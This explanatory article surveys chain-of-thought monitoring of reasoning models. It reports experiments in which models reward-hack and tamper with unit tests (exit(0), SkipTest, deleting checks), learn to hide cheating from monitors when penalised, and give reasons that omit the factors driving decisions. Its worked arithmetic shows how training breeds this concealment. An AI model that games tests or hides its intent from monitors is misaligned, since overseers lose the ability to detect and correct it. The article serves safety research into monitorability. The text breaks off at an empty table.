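# Reading a model's chain of thought when it is unknown how that reasoning was trained

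## What a reasoning trace is and what an evaluator does not know about it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate steps before it answers a question or takes an action. The text of those steps is the model's chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace. A reasoning model may write several pages of attempts and corrections on a mathematics problem before it returns a single number. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek all make reasoning models.

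Evaluators, the people inside and outside these companies who test models for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, read the traces because a model that cheats on a task often writes beforehand that it will. How much a trace reveals depends on the model's training, which may have rewarded some ways of reasoning, penalised others, or had the model copy reasoning from elsewhere. Each of these affects what the model writes. Outsiders usually do not know which of them happened, and developers can be mistaken about it too. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI found that they had accidentally graded the reasoning of released models during training.

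### How developers make a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train the model on a smaller set of worked examples, often with the reasoning written out, and it learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that checks the answer, a reward model (a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer) or a language model following written instructions.

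Most companies publish little about how they combine these stages. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the exception, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on such training methods, calls its recipe the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model. The account in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts with an experimental model, R1-Zero, for which the company skipped SFT altogether. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. A rule-based grader gave points for a correct answer and for placing the reasoning between designated tags, and it ignored what the reasoning contained. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

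advantage = (score of the attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all have the right format, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the whole text of each correct attempt more probable, including its reasoning, and makes the text of the wrong attempts less probable. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, that the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

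DeepSeek built R1 itself in four further stages, and each of them acted on the reasoning text.

| Stage | What the model learned from | What acted on the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| "Cold-start" fine-tuning | Thousands of example traces | Imitation of a conversational style |
| First RL stage | Rule-based scores for answers | A bonus for the share of words in the target language |
| Second fine-tuning | About 800,000 filtered samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems | Imitation of selected outputs from the previous stage |
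| Second RL stage | Rule-based scores, plus reward models for general queries | The language bonus again, and a safety reward model that read the reasoning |

DeepSeek's two reward models scored different parts of R1's response. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary that the user sees, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety reward model scored the entire response, including the reasoning, to catch harmful content anywhere. Each general query belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so the safety reward model scored R1's reasoning on the kind of prompt a safety evaluator is likely to use.

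Even this recipe is incomplete. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the model, reports that some of the cold-start traces came from R1-Zero and that human annotators corrected them, but that the exact mix was unknown. DeepSeek reports thousands of cold-start traces, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a figure of more than 100,000.

### Who sees the raw text, and why evaluators read it

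DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with the hardware to run the model can read everything it writes. The same is true of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the company will not show raw reasoning from its hosted models for the time being. Users of the hosted models o3 and o4-mini get only summaries, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Anthropic's documentation page *extended thinking* said in October 2025 that a separate model summarises the Claude 4 models' reasoning, and that customers who need the full text have to contact the company. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* listed a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that returned no reasoning unless the user asked for a summary. An outside evaluator may therefore be reading one model's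 summary of another model's reasoning, and if something is missing, cannot tell which model left it out.

Developers can read the originals and have found them useful. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using an older model, GPT-4o, as a monitor, which is a model or person that reads traces or actions to detect misbehaviour. The monitor caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the CoT than when it saw only the agent's actions. OpenAI later ran a monitor over a large sample of conversations representative of real use. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from its successor, gpt-5-thinking. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it found 84% of the deceptive cases. The 81% would carry over to real traffic only if deception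 were about as common there as in the test set.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect traces to be informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues set them out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper whose 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. One reason is that a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the CoT. Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer architecture, in which information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. A result from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only if the model writes it down and then processes it as text. Because models learn from human writing, people can by default understand what is in the CoT.

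The other is propensity, meaning that models tend to reason in writing even on tasks that don't require it. Training can weaken a habit more easily than it can remove an architectural limit, so it matters which of the two explains why monitoring has worked so far. Korbak and colleagues say this is unclear. They also point out that even when necessity forces some of the reasoning into the text, the incriminating part might not appear there, and that some harmful actions take little reasoning.

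### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Legibility is the extent to which a person can read and follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 to 4 and give a 4 only to reasoning in the same language as the user's prompt. Muddled or mistaken reasoning can still score 4 if a reader can follow it. They also measure coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the model's answer.

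Faithfulness is the extent to which the CoT states the factors that produced the answer. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* outlines the best-known test, by Turpin and colleagues (2023). They built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, and found that the feature changed the models' answers although none of the traces mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, at a relatively low rate. Tests like these can expose particular failures, but they cannot show that a trace is faithful. Emmons and colleagues note that this would require interpreting the network's internal computation as a reasoning process, which nobody can yet do perfectly.

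Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the material it receives. The original text of the *GPT-5 System Card* uses "monitorable" as shorthand for "faithful and legible", but a section that OpenAI added in April 2026 defines monitorability by what a monitor can infer from the trace about safety-relevant behaviour. The later definition is more useful because a trace can be wrong about a model's reasons and still reveal its behaviour.

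A trace can be monitorable for some questions and not for others, as an example from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* shows. A coding agent that had to make a set of software tests pass wrote that it would add a function to skip every test, explaining that a component called BuildTool did not exist yet. Suppose that this reason was false, and that the agent would have skipped the tests anyway because skipping had earned it reward before. The trace would then be unfaithful about the motive. A monitor looking for tampering would still catch the agent, since the plan is explicit in the trace. But a monitor that relied on the stated reason would wrongly predict that the tampering would stop once somebody had written BuildTool.

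### How training can shape a trace

Any effect of training that makes some reasoning texts more likely because of how they read is optimization pressure on the CoT, whether or not anybody intended it. Where the reward depends on the content of the CoT, the pressure is direct. Training can shape a trace by five routes:

- A developer can have a grader score the reasoning on purpose, as DeepSeek did with its safety reward model.
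- A grader can receive the reasoning by mistake, for instance through a software fault, and reward or penalise what it finds there.
- Rewards for the answer alone can change the reasoning too, an effect known as spillover, because largely the same network weights produce both.
- Fine-tuning can teach the model to imitate reasoning that another model, an earlier model or a person wrote, including that text's habits of omission.
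- Incentives on length or style, such as a penalty for long traces, can squeeze out steps that a monitor would need.

The routes can combine. R1's training included a grader that was deliberately given the reasoning, a language bonus and two rounds of imitation, and its helpfulness rewards may also have caused spillover. Korbak and colleagues add some less obvious routes. Human raters who see the CoT while judging answers may be influenced by it, and a reward model trained on their ratings then passes that preference on without being given a trace. And if developers use a CoT monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks, the loopholes that remain across training runs will tend to be those that models exploit without writing about them.

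### One clean trace, two histories

A coding agent's trace might read like a careful engineer's notes. In it, the agent finds a counter that goes up one time too many, compares two fixes and chooses one. The trace contains nothing about skipping tests or deceiving anyone.

In one training history, the developer graded only whether the finished code worked. The agent had no plan to cheat, so the trace contains none. In the other, a grader read the reasoning during training and took reward away whenever it found talk of cheating. The agent still cheated some of the time but stopped writing about it, which is called obfuscation. OpenAI researchers produced this behavior experimentally in work they published in March 2025. The traces from the two histories can match word for word. Evaluators need the trace because nobody can check every line of code when there are thousands of them, written by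 a better programmer than the reviewer. But a clean trace is evidence of good conduct only to the extent that a misbehaving model would have written something different, and that depends on how the model was trained.

An evaluator cannot tell the two histories apart by how well a trace is written. Emmons and colleagues had a language model score traces from five reasoning models on difficult problems the models had solved. R1 received 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage, although a grader had read its reasoning during training. A record of which graders the developer used, what text each of them received and whose reasoning the model imitated would help, but developers seldom release such records. The section on data and training in the *GPT-5 System Card* explains in a few sentences that the models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and names no graders. Lewis Tunstall,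 an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the DeepSeek paper for *Nature*, argued in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that without a norm of publishing such details, it becomes very hard to judge whether a system poses risks.

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called CoT monitoring a useful but fragile opportunity. They started from the premise that RL leaves the reasoning of these models largely without direct supervision, although R1 was already a partial exception. They asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, a developer might return to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training.

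The paper stopped short of calling for a ban on grading reasoning. It said it was plausible, though far from clear, that some supervision of the reasoning could make models substantially safer, and it accepted that a developer might give up a little monitorability for a large gain in safety. It took no position on whether companies should show raw traces to users, because users could report problems but companies would then be under pressure to make the traces look safe. The paper offered arguments and a research agenda but no experiments of its own, and it acknowledged that the field did not yet understand which kinds of pressure, and how much of each, a model's reasoning can undergo before monitorability suffers significantly.

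## Theory: how a reward changes what a model writes in its reasoning

The rule that updates a model's weights explains why reinforcement learning changes the reasoning even when no grader reads it. It also explains how a penalty on the reasoning can remove admissions of cheating without stopping the cheating.

### One score for every token

Call the prompt x, the chain of thought c and the answer y. Once a grader has scored an attempt, policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes DeepSeek's, change the model's weights θ as follows:

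change in θ = η × A × [∇ log P(c | x) + ∇ log P(y | x, c)]

Here η is the step size and A is the advantage, the attempt's score relative to the average. ∇ log P(c | x) is the direction to move the weights to make that trace more probable. The other expression is the corresponding direction for the answer, given the trace. Each is a sum over tokens. A grader that sees only y still determines A, and A multiplies both expressions, so rewarding a correct answer also makes the reasoning before it more likely.

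The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which DeepSeek later used for R1, gives every token of an output the same advantage. *SAEPO* (2026) calls this typical of training on outcomes and notes that it does not distinguish individual tokens' contributions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses a second network to estimate a separate value for each token. But that algorithm also trains the model on the tokens of the reasoning trace.

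Over many attempts, chance differences between samples average out, and the probability of a trace then changes according to the average score of the answers that follow it. Training the answers also affects the reasoning because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues give the example of training final answers to score well with a reward model, which could pull the reasoning towards the same high-scoring style.

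### A grader that docks candour

Suppose that a grader also gives the trace a score of its own, s(c), and that training adds it to the answer's score. The probability of a trace now depends on this sum:

average answer score after c + s(c)

If two traces lead to the same actions equally often, they earn the same answer score on average, so only s(c) determines which one training favours. But s(c) has no direct effect, on average, on what the model does after writing a trace, because every action that could follow that trace receives the same s(c), so it favours none of them. A penalty on writing about a plan therefore reduces cheating only if it steers the model towards traces that lead to honest work, or if changing how the model writes traces also changes how it acts, since the same weights produce both.

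In a simple example, a coding agent always cheats on a task by skipping the tests, and it always passes. It states this plan in its reasoning trace in 90% of attempts (candid) and leaves it out in the other 10% (silent). The grader gives 1 point for passing and subtracts 0.5 if the trace is candid.

Treat the two versions as single options, each with a logit, the number from which the model computes the option's probability. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the change after one attempt: the chosen option's logit moves by η × (1 − its probability) × A, and every other option's logit moves the opposite way, in proportion to that option's own probability. Averaged over all possible attempts, an option's logit changes by η × its probability × its advantage, according to a proof in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*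 (2026). With η set to 4, a large step that keeps the table short, the shares develop like this:

| Updates so far | Candid share | Silent share | Advantage of candid | Advantage of silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| 1 | 86% | 14% | −0.07 | +0.43 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | −0.16 | +0.34 |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | −0.27 | +0.23 |
| 5 | 24% | 76% | −0.38 | +0.12 |
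| 6 | 13% | 87% | −0.43 | +0.07 |

The agent cheats in every attempt, while its average score rises from 0.55 to 0.93. Without the penalty, both versions would earn 1 point, so both advantages would be zero and the shares would, on average, not change.

Silence takes much longer to spread if it starts out rare. If only 1% of attempts are silent at first, it takes nearly 30 updates for more than half to be silent, and from 0.1% it takes more than 250. Rare silence spreads even less readily in real training, which learns only from the attempts it samples. At 0.1%, about 98% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no silent one.

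Suppose the agent can also work honestly, and that honest attempts pass 40% of the time. Honest work then earns 0.4 on average, candid cheating earns 0.5 and silent cheating earns 1. If the developer raises the penalty for candid cheating to 0.8, it earns only 0.2, less than honest work. Some of the probability then moves to honest work, but silent cheating still earns the most, however large the penalty. To change that, the developer would have to catch the cheating in the code itself.

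Even a small penalty for candor can exert strong pressure, because DeepSeek's formula for R1 subtracts the group's mean from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts in a group cheat and pass, but 15 admit it in their reasoning and one doesn't. The silent attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each candid one gets −0.26, whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.01. The size of the penalty matters only when the answers' scores also differ.

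### Necessity and propensity

The agent in the example loses nothing by keeping quiet. Skipping tests takes little thought, and the agent announces it only out of propensity, or habit. The sums change with necessity, where the model cannot do the task without the written reasoning. Suppose that a different cheat requires a long plan, and that attempts without the written plan pass only 20% of the time. Silence now earns 0.2 and candour still earns 0.5 after the dock, so training favours candour. Silence pays only when

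dock for candour > pass rate with the reasoning written − pass rate without it

The right-hand side is zero for reasoning that is only a habit and large for reasoning that is necessary. Any penalty is enough to remove a habit, so mild pressure should reduce propensity first. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* offers the same view as a guess.

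In a comment on the essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a researcher describes an informal experiment with a similar result. The researcher trained a model to file reimbursement claims, rewarding larger payouts and penalising it for openly planning to lie. The model learned to overclaim while writing innocent traces, and it kept overclaiming when the researcher deleted the trace. The researcher had not managed to build a case in which the misbehaviour required planning and still got past the monitor.

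Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made the best-known argument for relying on necessity in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). As Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues summarise it in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), earlier studies had caught models hiding the influences on their answers only on tasks the models could do without written reasoning. On those tasks, the trace could be a justification for an answer the network had already computed. That explanation doesn't apply when the model needs the trace to reach the answer, and Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that the trace then becomes monitorable. Their experiments on tasks that required the trace found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability.

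Bürger and colleagues accept the distinction but find it too coarse. A model may need its trace to do the task but not to do what a monitor is looking for. For example, a coding agent might need pages of reasoning to understand a program but be able to decide to special-case a test without writing any.

The researchers tested this on a thyroid diagnosis task with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the correct diagnosis without reasoning. They removed one fact about the patient at a time and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a note about a possible thyroxine prescription influenced at least 24%, yet the model almost never gave either as a reason in its traces. When the researchers inserted the fact only after the model had settled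 on an answer in its trace, the patient's sex had 7% of its full effect and the thyroxine note had 14%. So most of the influence passed through the written reasoning, presumably by changing it in small ways that no sentence states.

The tasks were harmless and the models had at most 31 billion parameters, but the result still narrows what necessity can guarantee. Bürger and colleagues now suggest that a trace becomes monitorable when processing the property in question takes many consecutive steps of its own. Their hypothesis excludes models under direct optimization pressure, so an evaluator who doesn't know whether a grader read the reasoning can't rely on it.

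Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to do a task, it can still choose its wording. The post *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a task in which a model has to keep track of coin flips. A length penalty that conflicted with the task led the model to use abbreviations, and a reader could no longer tell for certain what it was tracking. The gap in the formula above can also shrink during training if the model learns to do more of the work without writing it out.

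### Text that training leaves behind

A trace can also mislead when training never penalised anything in it. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of what a trained model writes was correlated with reward at some point in training but no longer affects the answer. If the grader sees only answers, training raises the probability of a sentence that doesn't affect the answer as often as it lowers it, so training doesn't consistently remove such sentences.

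The essay builds on a loan experiment in *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to approve or reject loan applications. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, plus a little for correct formatting, and no grader scored its reasons. The model came to follow the rule in 99.5% of cases, but its reasoning cited factors such as income and job stability, never nationality. It treated a $1,090 deficit as a minor concern for a Canadian applicant and a serious risk for an otherwise identical American.

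The researchers explain this partly by what the model wrote before training. Training cannot reinforce a way of reasoning that never appears in the samples, and a chat model is unlikely to propose rejecting people for being American. They also tried other rules, such as approving people by age or income. The model tended to mention the decisive attribute more after training if mentioning it had correlated with correct answers beforehand, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones. Most of these shifts were small.

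To test whether the trained model needed its reasoning, one of the researchers forced it to answer immediately. It still followed the nationality rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% with a prompt that did not ask for reasoning. The essay concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But guessing would already give about 50%, so the reasoning may well have been contributing something.

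Another test in the original study supports that reading. When the researchers kept the trace fixed and switched the nationality in the prompt, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model was mostly following its own text. A commenter on *Do models say what they learn?* replied that the model had probably decided before it started writing, and that the trace merely stored the decision in a convenient form. When the researchers deleted the second half of the trace and let the model continue, only about 37% of recommendations stayed the same. "Vestigial" therefore describes the stated reasons better than it describes the whole trace, which still carried a verdict from the prompt to the answer.

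A missing motive is therefore weak evidence of a penalty on candour, because answer-only training can produce the same omission. Long, apparently sincere effort is just as ambiguous. In OpenAI's experiment with a penalty on talk of cheating, the model wrote long attempts at a solution before it cheated. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* speculates that these attempts were left over from early training, when cheating tended to follow a long failed attempt, rather than put on for the monitor. On this account, a model that can announce the cheat may learn to skip the attempt, but the penalty prevented this, so the attempts remained.

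Another commenter expected most leftovers to disappear under a length penalty, at least on tasks like those in training. The author agreed, but pointed out that a length penalty is itself a way of supervising the reasoning.

### How much pressure, and on what

By this arithmetic, no dock is too small to change a habit if training runs long enough. With a dock of 0.05 instead of 0.5, silence in the example passes 50% after about 34 updates instead of 4. Some recipes can stop this drift by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. If that penalty has weight β, the odds of silence settle at e^(dock ÷ β) times their starting value. With β at 0.04, as in the loan experiment, a dock of 0.05 would raise the silent share from 10% to 28%, while a dock of 0.5 would raise it almost to 100%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many recipes for reasoning models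 have switched this penalty off. We therefore can't rule out, on theory alone, that a weak signal matters in a very large training run.

The example cannot supply a number for a real model either, because it has one task and two options, whereas a real network shares its weights across many tasks. A model that learns to leave things out of its reasoning where a grader reads the trace might do the same on other tasks, or training on ungraded tasks might keep it candid. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* advises against putting strong direct pressure on the chain of thought because it is difficult to tell when a trace has become obfuscated.

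Training pressure could also make a trace easier to monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that damage is not inevitable and proposes rewarding traces for how much they reveal about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. The paper notes that this need not improve the detection of any particular property. Its more hopeful result assumes that training only adds relevant information to the trace, but in the case of the candid agent above, training removes it.

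Theory also gives little basis for predicting which properties of a trace change first. A grader that penalises mentions of cheating acts on a few sentences, and the rest can stay as readable and complete as before. A length penalty might remove steps while leaving admissions of cheating intact. How fast each property changes depends on how often the model already writes the alternative, how many correct answers it loses by doing so, and how the network generalises from one kind of text to another. The formulas take the first two factors as inputs and don't cover generalisation.

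## Experiments that graded the reasoning, and experiments that graded only the answer

Experiments can test whether real models learn silence the way the formulas predict. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported what they called the first experimental demonstration of obfuscation. They used a monitor to watch a frontier model's reasoning while it trained, and they trained a second, less advanced agent with the monitor's verdict included in its reward.

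### Watching a frontier model

The frontier model was OpenAI's most advanced at the time and belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini. It had to add features to code repositories and pass every unit test (a short program that checks one piece of the code). During training it found two reward hacks, which are ways to pass without doing the work. One was to call exit(0), which, because of a bug, ended the session before all the tests had run. The other was to raise a SkipTest exception from functions outside the testing framework, which made the framework skip its checks. Both hacks spread to nearly every training environment before the researchers fixed the bugs.

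The monitor was GPT-4o, prompted to look for evidence of hacking. Baker and colleagues compared a version that read only the agent's actions and outputs with one that also read the CoT. Both hacks leave recognisable text in the code, so a text search could find them afterwards and show how many each version had missed.

| What the monitor read | Share of exit(0) hacks caught | Share of SkipTest hacks caught | Share of both caught | Precision |
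|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and CoT | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision here is the share of the monitor's flags that matched one of the two hacks. It understates the monitor's accuracy because the prompt told the monitor to flag any kind of hacking, but a correct flag on any other kind counts as an error.

The monitor did find other kinds of hack. In one task, the model decompiled a reference solution that somebody had left among the files. In another, it wrote a stand-in for part of the pandas data library and deleted or gutted 19 other files until the tests passed. The model was often blunt about hacking in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The researchers noticed the exit(0) hack at about the same time as the monitor, but the monitor found the SkipTest hack first.

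The 95% comes from two hacks that people knew about and could search for. It would not include a hack that the model never wrote about and nobody noticed in the code. Baker and colleagues say they had come across few hacks the monitor missed, but had not yet looked systematically. OpenAI later ran broader tests, reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), and again found that monitors do better with the CoT than with actions alone. Longer traces were typically easier to monitor, and frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

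### Putting the monitor's verdict into the reward

For the second study, Baker and colleagues needed a measure of cheating that did not depend on the agent's reasoning. They left the unit tests and testing framework editable, but the prompt told the agent not to change them. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests after the agent's edits but failed at least one when they restored the originals. This gives a lower bound on cheating, since it would miss an agent that wrote the expected answers into its code. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the CoT.

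When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the agent soon learned that editing the tests was easier than fixing the code, and it wrote this openly in its reasoning. From about halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. Its recall, the share of real cases it flagged, rose because the agent hacked more and more openly, not because the monitor had changed.

The researchers then changed the rule, so that the agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. Under this rule, it solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first agent. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of those cases.

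OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* shows a typical case. The agent's reasoning about a faulty counter ended with a plan to correct the code, "or test adapted to behavior". It then deleted the check from the test and left a comment about adjusting the expectation. The quoted words were the only hint that it would do this.

Early in training, the penalised agent was more capable than the unpenalised one and hacked no more often, so the penalty was a clear improvement. Obfuscation appeared later, under the same penalty rule. "Low pressure" in this experiment therefore means a short period of training against the monitor, not a small penalty. The comparison does not show how a milder penalty would have worked.

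Baker and colleagues located the turning point by comparing training against the monitor with filtering, in which a developer leaves the monitor out of the reward and samples solutions until one passes. They simulated filtering with up to 32 attempts per task. By the middle of training, the unpenalised agent cheated so much and so openly that it often produced no acceptable solution, while the penalised agent always produced at least one. But from about a quarter of the way through training, hacks made up a rapidly growing share of the penalised agent's accepted solutions, while the unpenalised agent's share stayed low.

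A developer with an independent measure of cheating could stop training just before the turn and keep the better agent. Baker and colleagues had such a measure because they designed the tasks around it. On most tasks, a developer has only the monitor and could not detect the turn from a falling number of flags.

The hacks in this study were easy to carry out without mentioning them in the chain of thought, and the monitor could not see the edited tests. A monitor that also read the actions would have detected the hacks much more easily. Baker and colleagues expected complex hacks to be harder to hide, but they did not expect this to remain true as models became more capable.

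The same sequence has since appeared in a much smaller model. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short Python programs. The model could see two tests for each task, and the researchers used a third, hidden test to check whether its program worked in general or only returned the two expected answers. They had first fine-tuned the model lightly on examples of test-hacking so that it would try both approaches. When they penalised it for triggering a monitor, it hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went back to hacking. The monitor was an untrained copy of the same model and read only the prompt and the CoT, so it was easier to fool than GPT-4o.

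### When only the answer counted

Baker and colleagues' unpenalised agent became more candid as it trained. In two other tasks in the small-model study, the model became less candid, although the reward again depended only on the answer. In one, the model answered difficult mathematics questions, and the grader accepted the correct answer or any negative number. In the other, it translated mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. The grader checked only whether the translation compiled, so an empty statement also passed.

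On both tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply during training. The traces read like real attempts, some with correct intermediate steps, but the answers that followed exploited the loophole. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the obfuscation worse.

Scores for the quality of the writing did not reveal the problem. A language model judged the final traces for legibility and coverage on the 0-to-4 scales of Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues. Legibility was close to 4 on every task, whatever the reward. When the researchers added the monitor to the reward on the mathematics task, the model learned to write a fuller explanation of something it was not doing. Coverage rose from 2.13 to 3.27, even though the monitor then detected less.

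*Do models say what they learn?* shows the same gap without any cheating. In its loan-approval study, a small chat model learned within about 150 training steps to decide by nationality, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8% of its responses before training and 43.9% afterwards, mostly in a summary of the applicant's details. A monitor that counted these mentions would have detected almost no change, even though the basis of every decision had changed.

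The researchers repeated the experiment with other attributes, and the model learned nearly every rule. When gender decided the outcome, the share of responses that mentioned gender rose from about 75% to about 98%, but the model still seldom used gender to justify its decision. It gave the deciding factor as its reason much more often when the rule was to approve applicants whose income exceeded their expenses, which is also a respectable reason to approve a loan. The language model that judged the traces scored each one separately, so it could not detect inconsistencies between them. The researchers think their figures probably overstate how faithful the model was.

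No grader read the reasons in this study, but training penalised the model for moving away from the starting model. Such a penalty normally covers every token the model writes, including its reasoning, so it favours reasoning similar to what the starting model would have written. The starting model was very unlikely to argue from nationality, so the penalty may have helped to preserve the respectable reasons while the rewards changed the decisions. A developer could truthfully say that nobody had graded the reasoning even if training had put this kind of pressure on it.

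Released models also leave such factors out of their reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the relevant responses. This matches the small model's behavior after answer-only training, but a grader that penalized mentions of religion could have produced the same pattern, and so could imitation of tactful human writing.

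By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that RL on tasks with checkable answers can make a model's reasoning more monitorable without being designed to. It links the gain to the model giving a narrower, more predictable range of responses and attending more to the prompt. Training on problems of medium difficulty helped, extremely hard problems made almost no difference, and allowing longer traces during training could reduce the gain even when it improved performance.

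Difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. For the mathematics task with the negative-number loophole, the researchers kept only questions that another small model had solved in at most 10% of its attempts. Honest reasoning rarely earned reward on these questions, and hints in the prompt had already pointed the model to the loophole, so it didn't need to work anything out in writing. The loan rule didn't require any working out either. By contrast, Baker and colleagues' agent had to find its own way around the tests in an unfamiliar repository. These experiments used different models and different measures of monitorability, so comparing them can only support a hypothesis, but the comparison is consistent with the distinction between necessity and propensity.

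Penalising bad outputs, rather than rewarding correct ones, can also affect the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only the output led to obfuscated reasoning, including on tasks outside the training set. This matters for evaluators because most developers penalise harmful or dishonest answers, whether or not they also grade the CoT.

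### Paying for informative traces

Anwar and colleagues' own experiments put pressure on the reasoning deliberately and in the opposite direction. Their reward pays a model for writing traces that make its output easier to predict. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and the reward for an attempt is

[log P(output | prompt, its own trace) − log (average of P(output | prompt, trace) over all traces in the group)] ÷ length of the output

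This estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, given the prompt. Suppose an agent attempts a coding task four times, cheating twice and working honestly twice, and count cheating and honest work as the only two possible outputs. If the traces make the plan clear, the model might give cheating a probability of 90% after each cheating trace and 10% after each honest one. The average across the four traces is 50%, so the reward for a cheating attempt is log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59, before division by length. The reward for an honest attempt is the same. If all four traces read alike, the probability of cheating is 50% after each, and the reward is log(1), which is zero.

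The reward needs no labels for good and bad behaviour and no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. However, the reward would not encourage an agent to admit cheating if it cheats in every attempt, because the agent's output would be just as predictable whether or not its trace mentioned the cheating.

Anwar and colleagues made two additions. Within each group, they treated all rewards above the 75th percentile as equal, so that training concentrated on the less informative traces. They also limited how much the outputs following a given trace could differ from the original model's. Without that limit, a model could raise its score by developing a private code in which an innocent phrase meant that it was about to cheat. They applied the reward only to the reasoning tokens and the limit only to the output tokens.

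They tried the method on three models with damaged traces. The first was gpt-oss-120b after 200 training steps with a length penalty. A language model gave its traces a combined score for coverage and legibility. On difficult science questions, the penalty had lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, and the method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broad multiple-choice exam and 24% on competition mathematics. The claim in the paper's abstract that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too strong for this model.

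The second was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to hide test-hacking from a monitor. The third was another copy of gpt-oss-120b, playing a customer-support agent. It had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and disguise its reasons. For both, the researchers measured how often the model misbehaved and how much of the misbehaviour a monitor caught. The last row of the table shows the misbehaviour rate multiplied by the share the monitor missed.

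| | Coding model, before → after | Support model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
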